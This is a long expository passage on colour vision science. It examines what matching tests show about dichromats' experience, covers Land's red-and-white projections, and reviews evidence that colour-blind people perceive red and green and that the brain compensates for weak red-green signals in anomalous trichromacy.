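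Cerebral achromatopsia is different. The cones work, so A and B do produce different signals in the eye, and the difference disappears somewhere in the brain. A person could score at chance in any of these situations:

| Where A and B become indistinguishable | Who might be affected | Do A and B look the same? |
|---|---|---|
| In the cones | Protanopes and deuteranopes | Yes, if Identity is true |
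| Between the cones and the bridge locus | People with cerebral achromatopsia | Yes, if Identity is true |
| After the bridge locus, on the way to a choice or report | People with cerebral achromatopsia | Not necessarily |

To choose between the last two rows, a researcher would need to know where the bridge locus is. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence that two colours look the same to someone with brain damage than to someone with missing cones. The inference is even harder to make for patients who respond to colour differences they say they cannot see.

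### Which colour do the matching lights look?

Suppose that a protanope fails to tell two lights apart and that they do look the same to him. The fifth premise is that he must then lack an experience of red or of green. A small example shows why this doesn't follow. Take three lights, with their brightness adjusted to be equal for him. To a trichromat, the first (550 nanometres) looks yellowish green, the second (620) orange and the third (470) blue. The first two lie on almost the same confusion line, so the protanope accepts them as a match. He does not accept the third as a match for either. Here are three ways the lights might look to him:

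| | 550 nm | 620 nm | 470 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | Yellow | Yellow | Blue |
| Second possibility | Orange | Orange | Grey |
| Third possibility | A hue no trichromat has seen | The same unknown hue | Another unknown hue |

All three lead to the same matches. The test rules out only assignments in which the first two lights look different from each other, or the third looks the same as one of them.

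If there are five candidate appearances, say yellow, blue, orange, green and grey, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ways to assign them to the three lights. Only 5 × 4 = 20 of these fit the matches, because the first two lights must share an appearance and the third must have a different one. The test therefore eliminates 84% of the assignments. But for each light, each of the five appearances occurs in exactly 4 of the remaining 20, so the test gives no reason to think that the light at 550 nanometres looks yellow rather than orange or grey.

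More lights would not help. Matches show which lights share an appearance, and if all the appearances changed places in a consistent way, every match would stay as it was. (Philosophers have long asked whether two trichromats could differ from each other like this.)

Byrne and Hilbert reach the same conclusion from what they needed to predict a dichromat's matches. They used only facts about the receptors and the assumption that two lights match when they affect the receptors equally. They didn't need to assume anything about how the brain processes colour, or even that colours vary in hue. Predictions that make no use of hue can't show which hue anyone sees. So the green light in their example might look orange to a dichromat, but it might equally look grey or have a hue that trichromats never see.

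Chromaticity diagrams can hide this limit because publishers often print them in colour, with green at the top and red at the lower right. Byrne and Hilbert warn that the measurements behind these diagrams record whether two lights match, not how they look. Even if we knew that a protanope's only hues were yellow and blue, they point out, a banana might still look blue to him.

The matches do support a more modest claim. If lights that match also look the same, the three lights look three different colours to a trichromat but only two to the protanope. He therefore sees less variety among them, whatever his two colours are like. Discrimination tests can help to establish this difference in experience, but it concerns only how many colours these lights produce under these conditions, and people see colours under many others.

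### Edwin Land's two projectors

In the mid-1950s Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, was working on instant colour film. He repeated the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's 1861 demonstration, which made a colour picture by superimposing red, green and blue projections. According to *Red/White Projections and Rod-Lcone Color* (McCann, Benton and McKee, 2004), as Land and his colleagues were putting the equipment away, one of them, Meroe Morse, asked why the colours were still there when only red and white light was reaching the screen. Land replied that it was adaptation. At two the next morning he sat up in bed asking himself "what adaptation?", and by three he was on his way back to the laboratory.

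Land (1977) describes photographing a scene twice on black-and-white film, once through a red filter and once through a green one. He then projected the first picture in red light and the second in white light, so that the two images overlapped exactly on the screen. Mixtures of red and white fall on a straight line in the chromaticity diagram, and seen one at a time against a dark background they would look red, pink or white. But viewers of the whole picture saw nearly the full range of colours in the original scene. *Vision and Color* calls Land's demonstrations controversial, but confirms that the display took on a wide range of hues and tended to reproduce the original ones.

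The colour scientist Deane Judd suggested several explanations. Viewers' eyes might adapt to the reddish light, highlights in the picture might reveal the colour of the lighting, or viewers might remember the usual colours of familiar objects. Land tested each idea, according to McCann and colleagues, who had worked with him on related experiments. He showed the pictures for a thousandth of a second, used polarising filters to remove the highlights, and spray-painted oranges before photographing them. He found no evidence for any of Judd's explanations.

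The effect did not occur with every pair of images. Land's first paper on the subject described 22 experiments, and the last few produced no rich variety of colours. One of these combined a positive picture in red light with its own negative in white light. The screen then showed many proportions of red and white light, but not the variety of hues. The colours therefore depend on how the two images differ across the scene, as well as on the mixture of light at each point.

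A later experiment shows this more directly. Jeanne Benton drew a street scene with a red door on one side and a green awning on the other. The experimenters lit it unevenly, with more long-wavelength light on the awning and more middle-wavelength light on the door, so that the door and the awning sent the same amounts of both to the eye. The door still looked red and the awning green. So two patches that would match side by side on a dark screen can look like opposite colours when their surroundings differ.

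This is consistent with the principle that identical signals cause identical sensations. The light from the door is the same as the light from the awning, but their surroundings differ, so the brain as a whole receives different signals. If somebody replaced the light from the door with a metamer and left everything else alone, the door would look the same. This also applies to the colours a protanope confuses. If A and B affect his cones identically, one can always replace the other in the same surroundings without his noticing. But A in one scene might look different to him from B, or even from A itself, in another.

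Land's projections also make the fifth premise look weaker, because they resemble dichromatic vision. Every point on his screen can be described by two numbers, the amounts of red and white light, and a dichromat's cones also supply two numbers for each point in a scene. If the visual system can sometimes produce reds, yellows, greens and blues from images that vary in only two ways, then having only two types of cone does not prove that dichromats see only two hues.

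McCann and Benton came closer to the dichromat's situation in 1969 by stimulating only two types of receptor. They lit a patchwork of coloured papers with a long-wavelength light for the L cones and a much dimmer light of 546 nanometres, which was a hundred times too weak for the M and S cones, so only the rods could respond to it. The patchwork looked very colourful. Observers also compared a picture that stimulated the rods and L cones of one eye with a brighter picture that stimulated several types of cone in the other eye. When one of the brighter picture's lights was set near 495 nanometres, the two pictures had the same set of colours, apart from small differences in brightness and saturation.

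These results concern people with normal colour vision, whose brains developed with signals from three types of cone. They show that two types of receptor can be enough to produce many hues in such a brain. A dichromat's brain has never received the third cone signal and may lack whatever produces the extra hues. Broackes thinks some dichromats see red and green by gathering additional cues as their eyes move and the lighting changes. Land's work makes that easier to believe, but only evidence from dichromats can show whether it is true.

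### Trichromats have metamers too

The six-step argument would also apply to people with normal colour vision, because they have metamers too. An observer with a fourth type of cone might see that two such lights differ, and could conclude by the same argument that trichromats lack a colour experience. The claim that the lights look the same to a trichromat would be as secure as the corresponding claim about a protanope.

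Most trichromats would probably not feel that they were missing anything. *Color Perception and Neural Encoding* gives a reason to take that reaction seriously. Calling a metameric match a loss of information assumes that the purpose of colour vision is to detect physical differences between lights. The paper proposes instead that colour vision sorts visible objects into classes, and that things with different spectra can properly belong to the same class. On this view, a trichromat who sees two lemons as the same yellow has lost nothing relevant, even if the lemons reflect slightly different mixtures of wavelengths.

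A protanope could say the same about a red and a green that match for them. Trichromats would object that the two colours belong in different classes, and they do use the difference to pick ripe fruit and read signals. But people with three types of cone drew up those classes. An examiner who says that a protanope's vision "lacks" something is comparing it with the vision of those people, and an observer with four types of cone could likewise say that the examiner's vision lacks something.

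## Do people with only two cone types ever see red or green?

Some dichromats dispute the textbook view that those who confuse red with green see neither. John Dalton, genetically a deuteranope, saw only yellow, blue and perhaps purple in the spectrum, but he described many other colours around him in passages that Broackes collects. Crimson had a blue tinge by day and became "yellowish red" by candlelight. Ale and black tea, which other people called brown, looked green to him, while green woollen tablecloths looked "a dull, dark, brownish red". He mixed up reds, browns and greens, but he wrote as if looking red and looking green were different experiences, and as if neither was a kind of yellow.

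Other colour-blind people agree with the textbooks. A man named Scott wrote in 1778 that he knew of no green in the world. William Pole believed for thirty years that he could see red and green, then decided in 1859 that he had been deluding himself. Such descriptions can't settle the matter alone, but experiments have shown that dichromats often do better than clinical tests suggest.

### Larger samples

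The experiments behind the standard confusion lines used small patches of light, often only 1° or 2° wide (2° is about the width of a coin at arm's length). Willibald Nagel, who designed the standard anomaloscope and was himself a deuteranope, tried larger ones. In 1905 he reported that for any green light he could find a yellow, brown, white or grey that a dichromat would confuse with it, but that he could not do this for a vivid red once the patch was at least 10° wide. He then tested 30 more protanopes and deuteranopes, and reported in 1910 that all of them recognised red with certainty in large areas, even when it was quite pale. His largest panels measured half to three-quarters of a square metre and stood less than a metre away, so they filled at least 50° of the person's view.

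Researchers confirmed the effect of size much later. In 1977 Vivianne Smith and Joel Pokorny, vision scientists in Chicago, gave dichromats the usual anomaloscope task of matching yellow with red or green. With a field of 1° they accepted the match, as dichromats should, but with a field of 8° they rejected it, as a trichromat would. Robert Boynton's group found a similar improvement in naming. Nearly all the dichromats could name reds and greens with some success when the coloured lights were 8° wide and lasted five seconds, but not when they were 1° wide and lasted a thirtieth of a second. One exception was a protanope whom Allen Nagy tested in 1980, who accepted every mixture of red and green as a match for yellow even when the field was 12° wide.

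Most dichromats who fail a clinical test with small samples can therefore tell apart larger samples of the same colours. But they might do so without seeing red or green, so Nagel's other experiment is more relevant to experience. He wore deep red filters for half an hour and then took them off. For about a minute, red objects looked brown, yellow, grey or blue to him, and then the red slowly came back. He wrote that he had never seen the world this way before, although other people said a dichromat must always see it like this.

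In this experiment Nagel was comparing two of his own experiences, so it matters less whether he used the word "red" as trichromats do. If red things had always looked dark yellow to him, it is hard to see why that appearance should have struck him as new. But half an hour of red light upsets the balance of anyone's colour vision, so he should have noticed some change whichever theory is right. He was also a single observer who knew what was at stake.

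### Naming colours that they put in the wrong order

In a study published in 1978, Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich gave three protanopes the Farnsworth D-15 test. All three arranged the coloured caps in a typically confused order, but two of them then named the caps' colours as correctly as a trichromat would. The coloured part of each cap is 12.5 millimetres wide, or about 1.4° from half a metre away, so the samples were probably too small for their size to explain this success.

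Jameson and Hurvich thought the protanopes were using lightness. Red surfaces look darker to protanopes than to other people, because long-wavelength light has little effect on their eyes. A red cap and a green cap might both look dull yellow to a protanope, with the red one darker. Protanopes hear other people use colour words all their lives, so they could have learned the rule "if dark, then red". The paper's subtitle sums up this view: "'Reds' and 'greens' don't look alike but their colors do."

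Broackes objects that the rule does not fit the answers. Many greens are darker than many reds, and one cap in the test was an exception to the rule, yet both protanopes named it correctly, as Jameson and Hurvich acknowledged. This refutes the simple rule, but one cap and two people are not much evidence, and a more complicated rule might have given the right answer. For example, a protanope could consider how yellow or blue a sample looks as well as how dark it is.

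Moreira, Álvaro and colleagues (2016), in *Colorimetry and Dichromatic Vision*, describe a test of that possibility. For each of the 11 basic Spanish colour words, 17 dichromats picked out the samples it applied to from a set of 102. The researchers then tried to predict these choices with two models. The first used only the sample's lightness and its position between yellow and blue, both calculated for a dichromat's cones. The second added the sample's distance along a confusion line, which a person with only two cone types should be unable to detect. The first model explained 56% of the variation in protanopes' use of the word for green, and the second explained 96%. Adding a variable usually improves a model's fit a little, but this improvement was large. The protanopes evidently had some information about red and green beyond lightness and yellow-blue position.

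Correct naming may still reveal little about how the samples looked. Bonnardel (2006), in *Color naming and categorization in inherited color vision deficiencies*, had people sort 140 coloured samples into as many groups as they liked, then into at most eight groups, and finally under eight colour names. The colour-deficient participants formed much the same categories as the trichromats. Agreement was highest in the naming task, at 77% among the colour-deficient participants and 82% among the trichromats. (These figures measure how far the members of each group agreed with one another.)

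Bonnardel also used the naming answers to map how each person related the colours. When colour-deficient people judge directly how alike two colours look, their maps usually shrink in the red-green direction, but the maps based on naming shrank in the yellow-blue direction. Bonnardel concluded that the participants were relying largely on what they had learned about colour words.

Later studies ran into the same difficulty. Martin and Gegenfurtner (2024), in *Color categories in color anomalous trichromats and dichromats*, had people sort 450 samples into 11 categories. Colour-deficient participants agreed with trichromats more than simulations of their vision predicted, especially on typical examples of each colour. But most samples were strongly coloured, and the participants knew that the set covered the whole range of colours, which could have helped them sort strategically. Nagy, Németh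 and colleagues (2014), in *Variability and systematic differences in normal, protan, and deutan color naming*, also found better naming than they expected, this time with nearly pure spectral lights, and suspected that people were using cues other than colour.

### Where the extra information could come from

Rods are one candidate for a third receptor type, because they respond to a different range of wavelengths from the L and M cones. The centre of the retina has no rods, which would explain why the effect is absent with small patches. Smith and Pokorny's large-field matches fitted this idea, because the extra receptor seemed to have the sensitivity of the rod pigment.

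Experiments that disable the rods have given conflicting results. In 1979, Nagy and Boynton exposed dichromats to intense white light for four minutes and tested them about five minutes later, when the cones should have recovered but the rods should not. The dichromats named the colours of lights 12° wide only slightly worse than before. In 1987, Ethan Montag and Boynton found that a protanope was bad at naming the colours of surfaces after similar treatment. In 1994, Montag found that ordinary lighting bright enough to overload the rods did not impair naming, and he withdrew the earlier conclusion.

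Several of these researchers suggested instead that the dichromats had a few cones of the missing type. Genetic studies make this plausible for some people. *Modeling color percepts of dichromats* (Wachtler, Dohrmann and Hertel, 2004) cites a survey in which only 13 of 34 protanopes and 28 of 57 deuteranopes had a single gene for an L or M pigment. The others had more complicated sets of genes, so some may have had two slightly different kinds of cone. Even cones with the same pigment can differ if some contain more of it than others.

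The retina also varies from place to place. A yellow pigment covers its central region, about 4° across, and absorbs some of the short-wavelength light. Somebody who looks straight at a leaf and then slightly to one side of it sees the leaf first through the pigment and then without it. Broackes calculates that the pigment shifts the peak sensitivity of the S cones by about 10 nanometres. A protanope's two cone types could therefore provide more than two kinds of signal as the eyes move.

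Changes in lighting could help in a similar way. When a cloud covers the sun, the light on a surface becomes bluer. A green surface reflects more of this bluer light than a red one, so a red and a green that matched in sunlight may no longer match. Broackes used published measurements of 15 artists' pigments to calculate how large the difference would be for a protanope. He compared direct sunlight with light from the sky alone, and assumed that the scene's average brightness stayed the same.

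Green pigments became relatively lighter in the bluer light and red ones relatively darker, but blues also became lighter and yellows darker. A protanope would therefore have to separate the two effects. Broackes's method uses the fact that a protanope can already tell how yellow or blue each pigment is. He estimated from the strongest yellow and the strongest blue how much change to expect at each position on the yellow-blue scale, and subtracted it:

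| Pigment | Change in brightness for a protanope | Part due to yellowness or blueness | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt blue | +5.4% | +4.2% | +1.2% |
| Cadmium yellow | −4.1% | −4.0% | −0.1% |
| Viridian (a green) | +2.9% | +0.2% | +2.7% |
| Cadmium red | −2.3% | 0.0% | −2.3% |

The remainder estimates greenness or redness. When Broackes used it to place all 15 pigments on a chromaticity diagram, most landed near their true positions. The average error was less than two-thirds of the distance between the two most similar pigments, although some of the blues were well off. Broackes also calculated how the paints' brightness would change for a protanope with and without the yellow filter in the eye. Greens again became brighter relative to comparable reds, but the pattern had more exceptions, so he expects estimates of redness and greenness based on it to be less accurate.

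The calculation shows that two cone types can provide information about all three dimensions of colour if the person sees a surface under more than one light, but it doesn't show that anyone uses this information. To use it, a protanope would have to pick out changes of only a few per cent while clouds and shadows caused much larger changes in overall brightness, and would also have to keep track of the lighting. There is some evidence that dichromats can keep track of the lighting. In *Robust colour constancy in red-green dichromats*, Álvaro, Linhares and colleagues (2017) showed seven dichromats natural scenes under simulated daylight and found that they had good colour constancy, the ability to see a surface's colour as stable when the light changes.

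### Four hues from two signals

Wachtler and colleagues propose that a dichromat could see red and green without such extra information. They showed 2°-wide patches of nearly pure spectral light to four protanopes and three deuteranopes, and asked them to estimate the proportions of blue, yellow, green and red in each patch. Genetic tests on one protanope and one deuteranope found only one L or M pigment gene in each person, so these two had no hidden third cone pigment.

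All seven reported blue at short wavelengths and a narrow band of green near 504 nanometres. Above 530 nanometres they typically reported mixtures of yellow and red, with more red at longer wavelengths. They also reported a little red at the violet end of the spectrum, as trichromats do. The long-wavelength lights looked much redder when dim and much yellower when bright.

Standard opponent-process models can't explain these answers, because taking out the L cones leaves only a yellow-blue signal. The new model sends the protanope's M signal along two paths. One path passes it on unchanged. The other compresses it, which boosts weak signals relative to strong ones, and then subtracts the S signal. If *Q* stands for the result of the second path, the model for a protanope is:

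- *Q* = compressed *M* − 5*S*, or zero if this is negative
- red-green signal = *S* − 8*M* + 8*Q*, where positive means red and negative means green
- blue-yellow signal = 5*S* − 0.35(*M* + *Q*), where positive means blue and negative means yellow

The following example uses these weights with invented cone responses, and a square root for the compression:

| Light | *S* | *M* | *Q* | Red-green | Blue-yellow | Predicted appearance |
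|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violet | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | +0.18 | +2.49 | 93% blue, 7% red |
| Blue-green | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | −1.90 | +0.41 | 82% green, 18% blue |
| Long-wavelength, dim | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | +1.28 | −0.08 | 94% red, 6% yellow |
| Long-wavelength, bright | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | +0.72 | −0.60 | 55% red, 45% yellow |

The example reproduces the pattern in the participants' answers, including the shift from red to yellow as the light gets brighter. But *Q* depends only on *S* and *M*, so any two lights that produce the same *S* and *M* responses will still match. The model therefore explains how someone might see four hues while still making all the usual confusions, but not how dichromats tell large red and green stimuli apart. Wachtler and colleagues chose the weights by hand to reproduce the general pattern, so the good fit is only modest support for the model.

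The lightness rule could explain much of the same data, because it also predicts that people will call a dim light red. In 1935 F. H. G. Pitt gradually dimmed a green light of 530 nanometres, and his dichromatic participants called it first yellow, then reddish yellow, then red. Pitt thought they saw a single yellow getting darker and gave it different names. Broackes replies that the hue they saw may really have changed. Wachtler and colleagues' experiment is ambiguous in a similar way, because for technical reasons their lights were dimmer at both ends of the spectrum, where participants reported red.

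Wachtler and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that the participants did see red. Their answers stayed consistent over several weeks, and they said that the red in violet had the same quality as the red in orange. The hues trichromats see also shift with brightness, though less strongly. Finally, some women who carry a gene for colour blindness have patches of retina that lack one cone type. They know what red looks like from the rest of the retina, and in a 1976 study they reported that a small spot of red light still looked red when it fell on a patch without L cones. This is good evidence that two cone types can produce an experience of red, but these women's brains, unlike a protanope's, had received signals from three cone types all their lives.

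### Seeing red or working it out

In 1855 James Clerk Maxwell described a clear case of working out an object's colour. He gave a colour-blind man, whom he called Mr X, a red glass and a green glass to look through. A red object looks brighter through the red glass and a green one through the green glass, so Mr X could tell them apart with certainty. Maxwell thought that with practice the process might come to work "unconsciously like a new sense", but that Mr X could never acquire other people's sensation of red. On this view, dichromats who name reds correctly are like the driver in Byrne and Hilbert's garage example, who knows that the car is blue although it doesn't look blue. Byrne and Hilbert therefore think colour language is little help in finding out how things look to dichromats.

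Broackes compares colour with depth. Someone with one eye gets only a flat image at any moment, but by moving their head they can get much of the information a second eye would provide. One thing then actually looks nearer to them than another; they don't merely conclude that it is. The Nawab of Pataudi became captain of the Indian cricket team in 1962 after losing the sight of one eye. Broackes argues that if the brain can turn changing views into an experience of depth, it may be able to turn changing light into an experience of red.

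The comparison makes this possible but doesn't show that it happens. Broackes also describes his own experience as a protanomalous observer. When he looks at an autumn tree, he may notice no strong contrast at first, and then the tips of the leaves suddenly look red against their green centres. It is hard to explain this as only a change of opinion. But Broackes has a third cone type, so his case does not show that a dichromat could have the same experience.

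Colour preferences let researchers study people's responses to colour without relying on names. In a 2015 study that Moreira and colleagues summarise, Leticia Álvaro and others asked 32 dichromats and 32 trichromats to rate 24 colours from 1 to 10. Trichromats liked blue best and yellow-green least, whereas dichromats liked yellow best. The strength of the yellow-blue signal explained 61% of the variation in protanopes' ratings, while deuteranopes' ratings showed some sign of a remaining red-green signal. These results fit the textbook view better for protanopes than for deuteranopes. Preferences don't reveal experience directly either, since men in both groups preferred the colours they could name quickly and consistently.

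Dichromats seem to know which colours they confuse. Moreira, Lillo and Álvaro (2021), in *"Red-Green" or "Brown-Green" Dichromats?*, asked 31 dichromats which basic colours they had difficulty telling apart. Their answers closely matched the confusions that dichromats made when picking out samples. This is a reason to take their reports seriously, though it is easier to know which colours one confuses than whether one sees red as other people do.

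A better experiment would ask about relations between colours instead of their names. Broackes proposes three rows of large samples that all begin with the same yellow. One gradually turns red, another green, and the third grey. If a deuteranope sees only yellows, blues and greys, all three rows should look like a yellow fading towards grey. Someone who had learned to infer the colour might correctly call the end of the first row red, but it should still look pale and greyish to them. If they see red, that end should look as vivid as the yellow at the other.

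The experimenter could then extend the first row beyond red into purple and ask where the red looks purest. Trichromats can pick out a red that contains no yellow or blue. On the textbook view, that sample should not stand out to a deuteranope, because it would look like another greyish yellow in the row.

The test would need precautions, because a person who had worked out that a sample was red might also remember that reds are usually vivid. The experimenter could vary the samples' lightness at random, as Ishihara did with his dots, and ask for quick choices of the more colourful of two samples without naming any colours. The same person could then repeat the test with patches 1° wide. If a deuteranope judged the large reds vivid and the small ones greyish, a learned association with the word "red" would be a poor explanation. The result would be strong evidence that the large samples gave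 the person a third dimension of colour experience, though the hues might not be the ones trichromats see.

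## Do the tests overstate the loss in mild colour blindness?

Most colour-blind men who fail an Ishihara test are anomalous trichromats, who make up about 6% of men of European descent. Their eyes still produce a red-green signal, but it is weak because two of their cone types respond almost alike. The peak wavelengths of these two types are normally about 30 nanometres apart, but in anomalous trichromats the gap can shrink to between 2 and 12 nanometres (Emery, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2021, *Color perception and compensation in color deficiencies assessed with hue scaling*).

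The smallest colour difference a person can see doesn't reliably predict how big a large difference looks to them. Simulations of colour blindness usually assume that a tomato looks only a fifth as red to somebody whose red-green threshold is five times the average, but a tomato's redness is far above anyone's threshold.

### How a weak signal can look strong

A threshold depends on how strong the signal is relative to noise, the random variation in the responses of receptors and nerve cells. A person will often miss a colour difference that changes the response by less than the noise does. The apparent size of a large difference depends mostly on the strength of the signal that reaches the later stages of vision, and those stages could amplify that signal.

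Suppose, in invented units, that a normal eye produces one unit of signal for each unit of red-green difference, that an anomalous eye produces a fifth as much, and that a person notices a difference when the signal equals the noise:

| | Signal from a difference of 50 | Noise | Smallest visible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Anomalous, no amplifier | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Anomalous, noise enters before a fivefold amplifier | 50 | 5 | 5 |
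| Anomalous, noise enters after a fivefold amplifier | 50 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the amplifier multiplies the noise along with the signal. The large difference looks as big as it does to anyone else, but the threshold is still five times the normal level. This person would fail a colour-vision test but might still see vivid reds. In the fourth row, the amplifier restores both the apparent size of the large difference and the threshold, which could explain why some people with shifted cone pigments discriminate colours as well as anyone.

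Fine stripes need more contrast than broad ones to be seen, but once both are clearly visible, they look about equally strong. Donald MacLeod, a vision scientist who is deuteranomalous, has proposed that the brain similarly amplifies weak colour signals. A nerve cell can respond only over a limited range, and without amplification, weak signals would use only a small part of that range.

### Rating and describing large differences

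Boehm, MacLeod and Bosten (2014), in *Compensation for red-green contrast loss in anomalous trichromats*, measured both thresholds and apparent colour differences in the same 15 normal, nine deuteranomalous and five protanomalous trichromats. To measure thresholds, they asked participants to choose which of four alternatives contained a colour difference. Participants also judged how different 25 colours looked from one another. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn these judgments into a map for each person, on which colours that looked more different lay further apart.

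The researchers compared red-green with blue-yellow in both tasks. The deuteranomalous group's relative red-green sensitivity at threshold was 38% of normal, but the red-green differences on their colour maps were 86% of normal. For the protanomalous group, the figures were 19% and 67%. Both groups' maps were therefore much less squashed than expected from their thresholds.

Emery and colleagues used hue scaling, in which people describe a colour by the percentages of red or green and of blue or yellow that they see in it. They showed 36 colours around the hue circle to seven deuteranomalous and three protanomalous men, and compared their answers with those of 26 normal trichromats. The anomalous group's red-green sensitivity at threshold, relative to blue-yellow, was about 16% of normal, but the red-green component in their descriptions was 66% of normal, about four times what the thresholds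 predicted.

An orange that a normal trichromat calls half red and half yellow should look about 14% red if its redness is 16% as strong and its yellowness is unchanged. If its redness is 66% as strong, it should look about 40% red.

Individual men varied widely around these averages. Three of the ten gave descriptions close to the normal average, while one protanomalous man never used red for any of the 36 colours. The men with the highest thresholds were not reliably the ones who reported the least red and green, so a man's threshold was a poor guide to how colourful his descriptions would be.

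The simplest version of the amplifier would boost noise as well as signal, so the anomalous group should have given less consistent answers when they saw the same colour again. They were about as consistent as the normal group. However, Emery and colleagues measured only hue, and judgments of how strong a colour looks might be noisier.

### Amplified signals or learned descriptions?

A person could give normal answers without seeing colours normally. Someone who has only ever seen faint reds may call the strongest of them "very red", just as dichromats learn to use colour names much as other people do. Isherwood and colleagues raise this problem for all studies that rely on subjective reports. It could also affect ratings of difference, because people may stretch the scale to fit the range of differences they are used to.

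In *Color Compensation in Anomalous Trichromats Assessed with fMRI* (2021), Tregillus, Isherwood and colleagues looked for amplification in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity. Seven anomalous and seven normal trichromats took part in one or both of two experiments, with five anomalous participants in each. They looked at red-green and blue-yellow patterns of four strengths. Their task was to watch the centre of the screen for a change from black to white or, in the second experiment, for particular numbers in a rapid stream, rather than to judge the colours.

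The anomalous group's red-green thresholds were 7.3 times the normal average. Their responses to the red-green patterns were weaker than normal in the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, but the researchers found no difference between the groups in the next two areas, V2 and V3. They estimated that the contrast would have to be amplified 2.9 times in V1, 6.4 times in V2 and 7.8 times in V3 for the responses predicted from the thresholds to match those measured. Only the V2 and V3 figures were reliably above 1 (no amplification).

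Learned colour names can't easily explain these responses, since the participants were busy with another task. But five people are too few to show that the groups were equal in V2 and V3, and the estimates varied widely between individuals. A normal response in V2 also doesn't establish a normal experience of red, because nobody knows whether experience depends directly on activity there.

In *Color contrast adaptation and compensation in color deficiencies*, Basim, Goddard and colleagues (2025) found behavioural evidence that also doesn't rely on colour names. They had 15 normal and 15 anomalous trichromats watch squares flicker between reddish and greenish for two minutes. Such flicker temporarily makes faint reds and greens harder to detect, and stronger colour signals have a larger effect. The participants then said which of four squares had changed colour. If the brain doesn't amplify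 anomalous trichromats' weak colour signals, the flicker should have little effect on their performance.

To estimate how small the effect would be without amplification, the team repeated the experiment with normal observers, reducing the colour contrast by a factor of up to 15. All ten deuteranomalous participants showed a larger effect than this baseline predicted. On average, the flicker raised their thresholds by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2.5 for normal trichromats. Four of the five protanomalous participants were slightly below the baseline, while the fifth had one of the largest effects. The deuteranomalous results are good evidence that the brain amplifies colour signals, but by less than the fMRI responses in V2 and V3 suggested.

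Amplification should also make small changes in a strong red harder to see. People with normal colour vision have this difficulty because the visual system compresses strong colour signals. *Color discrimination in anomalous trichromacy* (Boehm, Bosten and MacLeod, 2021) therefore compared how well people noticed small changes from white and from saturated reds and greens. The anomalous trichromats' results ruled out a complete absence of compensation but did not fit simple models of an amplifier.

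### How much of the loss the brain makes up

Reaction times provide the main evidence against a general restoration of colour. In *Task-dependent contrast gain in anomalous trichromats* (2021), Vanston, Tregillus and colleagues gave seven anomalous and seven normal trichromats three tasks. The anomalous group needed 6.4 times as much red-green contrast as the normal group to detect a pattern, but only 2.1 times as much to make it look as strong as a grey one. When they had to press a button as soon as a coloured square appeared, they responded as slowly as normal observers did to colours 10.9 times weaker. This loss was not reliably different from the 6.4-fold loss in detection, so the third task revealed no compensation.

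One explanation is that fast responses depend on signals from a stage of vision before the amplification. The tasks also differed in where the stimuli appeared, with the squares to one side of the screen and the patterns in the centre.

The results are easier to compare as percentages of normal. In the deuteranomalous group that Boehm and colleagues tested, sensitivity was 62 percentage points below normal at threshold, but apparent differences were only 14 points below. That group had made up 48 of the 62 points, or 77% of the loss. The same calculation gives:

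| Study and task | Sensitivity at threshold | Strength of large differences | Share of loss made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm and colleagues, judged differences, deuteranomalous | 38% | 86% | 77% |
| Boehm and colleagues, judged differences, protanomalous | 19% | 67% | 59% |
| Emery and colleagues, hue scaling | 16% | 66% | 60% |
| Vanston and colleagues, matching contrast | 16% | 48% | 38% |
| Vanston and colleagues, reaction times | 16% | 9% | None |

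These percentages are rough because the groups were small and the tasks measured different things. But in judgments of appearance, anomalous trichromats seem to compensate for between two-fifths and four-fifths of the loss on average. The fMRI results suggest that compensation is near 100% in V2 and V3.

In *Suprathreshold contrast response in normal and anomalous trichromats* (2020), Knoblauch, Marsh-Armstrong and Werner suggest one way the compensation may be incomplete. They showed nine people of each type three patterns at a time and asked which of two was closer in contrast to the third. From the answers, they worked out how quickly a pattern's apparent strength grew with contrast. For red-green patterns, apparent strength rose more steeply in anomalous trichromats than in normal ones but levelled off at a lower maximum. This evidence suggests that amplification helps anomalous trichromats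 most with faint but visible reds, and that the strongest reds still look weaker to them than to other people.

The studies also disagree about whether the two kinds of anomalous trichromat, deuteranomalous and protanomalous, differ. Basim, Ishaq and colleagues (2025), in *Achromatic loci in normal and anomalous trichromats*, asked people to label each of 121 colours as white or grey, or with one of eight colour names. Without compensation, the range of colours a person calls grey should grow in proportion to their threshold. It grew much less in all ten deuteranomalous participants, even those with thresholds up to 20 times the normal level. Some of the five protanomalous participants called most of the colours white or grey, although their thresholds were lower on average. Knoblauch and colleagues found little difference between the two groups, and nothing obvious in the cone pigments would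 explain one.

Basim, Goddard and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of tasks in *Task-Dependent Compensation in Anomalous Trichromacy*, giving the same 17 anomalous and 15 normal trichromats five tasks with similar colours. Compensation was strongest when people picked the best examples of a hue or compared contrasts, weaker after adaptation to flicker, and weakest in reaction times. Learned naming may have helped people choose hues, but comparing contrasts needs no colour names. The most likely explanation is that the brain amplifies the red-green signal and people also learn to make good use of what they see.

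An examiner who treats an Ishihara score as a measure of missing colour experience tends to overestimate how much a typical anomalous trichromat lacks. The test doesn't overstate the difficulty with small or faint colour differences, which may matter a great deal to an electrician or a pilot.

### Colours that normal trichromats cannot tell apart

Thresholds and ratings both compare anomalous trichromats with normal ones on colours that normal trichromats can distinguish. In their 2005 experiment, Bosten and colleagues instead used colours that normal trichromats cannot distinguish. A deuteranomalous person has two slightly different L pigments in place of the normal L and M, so some pairs of surfaces that are metamers for a normal eye should produce different signals in theirs. Suppose two paints both produce responses of 50 in the L cones and 40 in the M cones (the numbers are invented),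 so they match for a normal trichromat. If the deuteranomalous person's shifted cones respond with 46 to one paint and 44 to the other, they do not match for that person.

The team painted 15 discs, each 4 centimetres across, in dull greens. Some were mixed from cadmium yellow and cobalt blue, and the others from yellow oxide and ultramarine. Under an amber light, the two sets contained pairs that looked almost identical to a normal eye. Three deuteranomalous and seven normal trichromats rated the difference between every pair of discs from 0 to 10, and the researchers mapped the ratings using multidimensional scaling.

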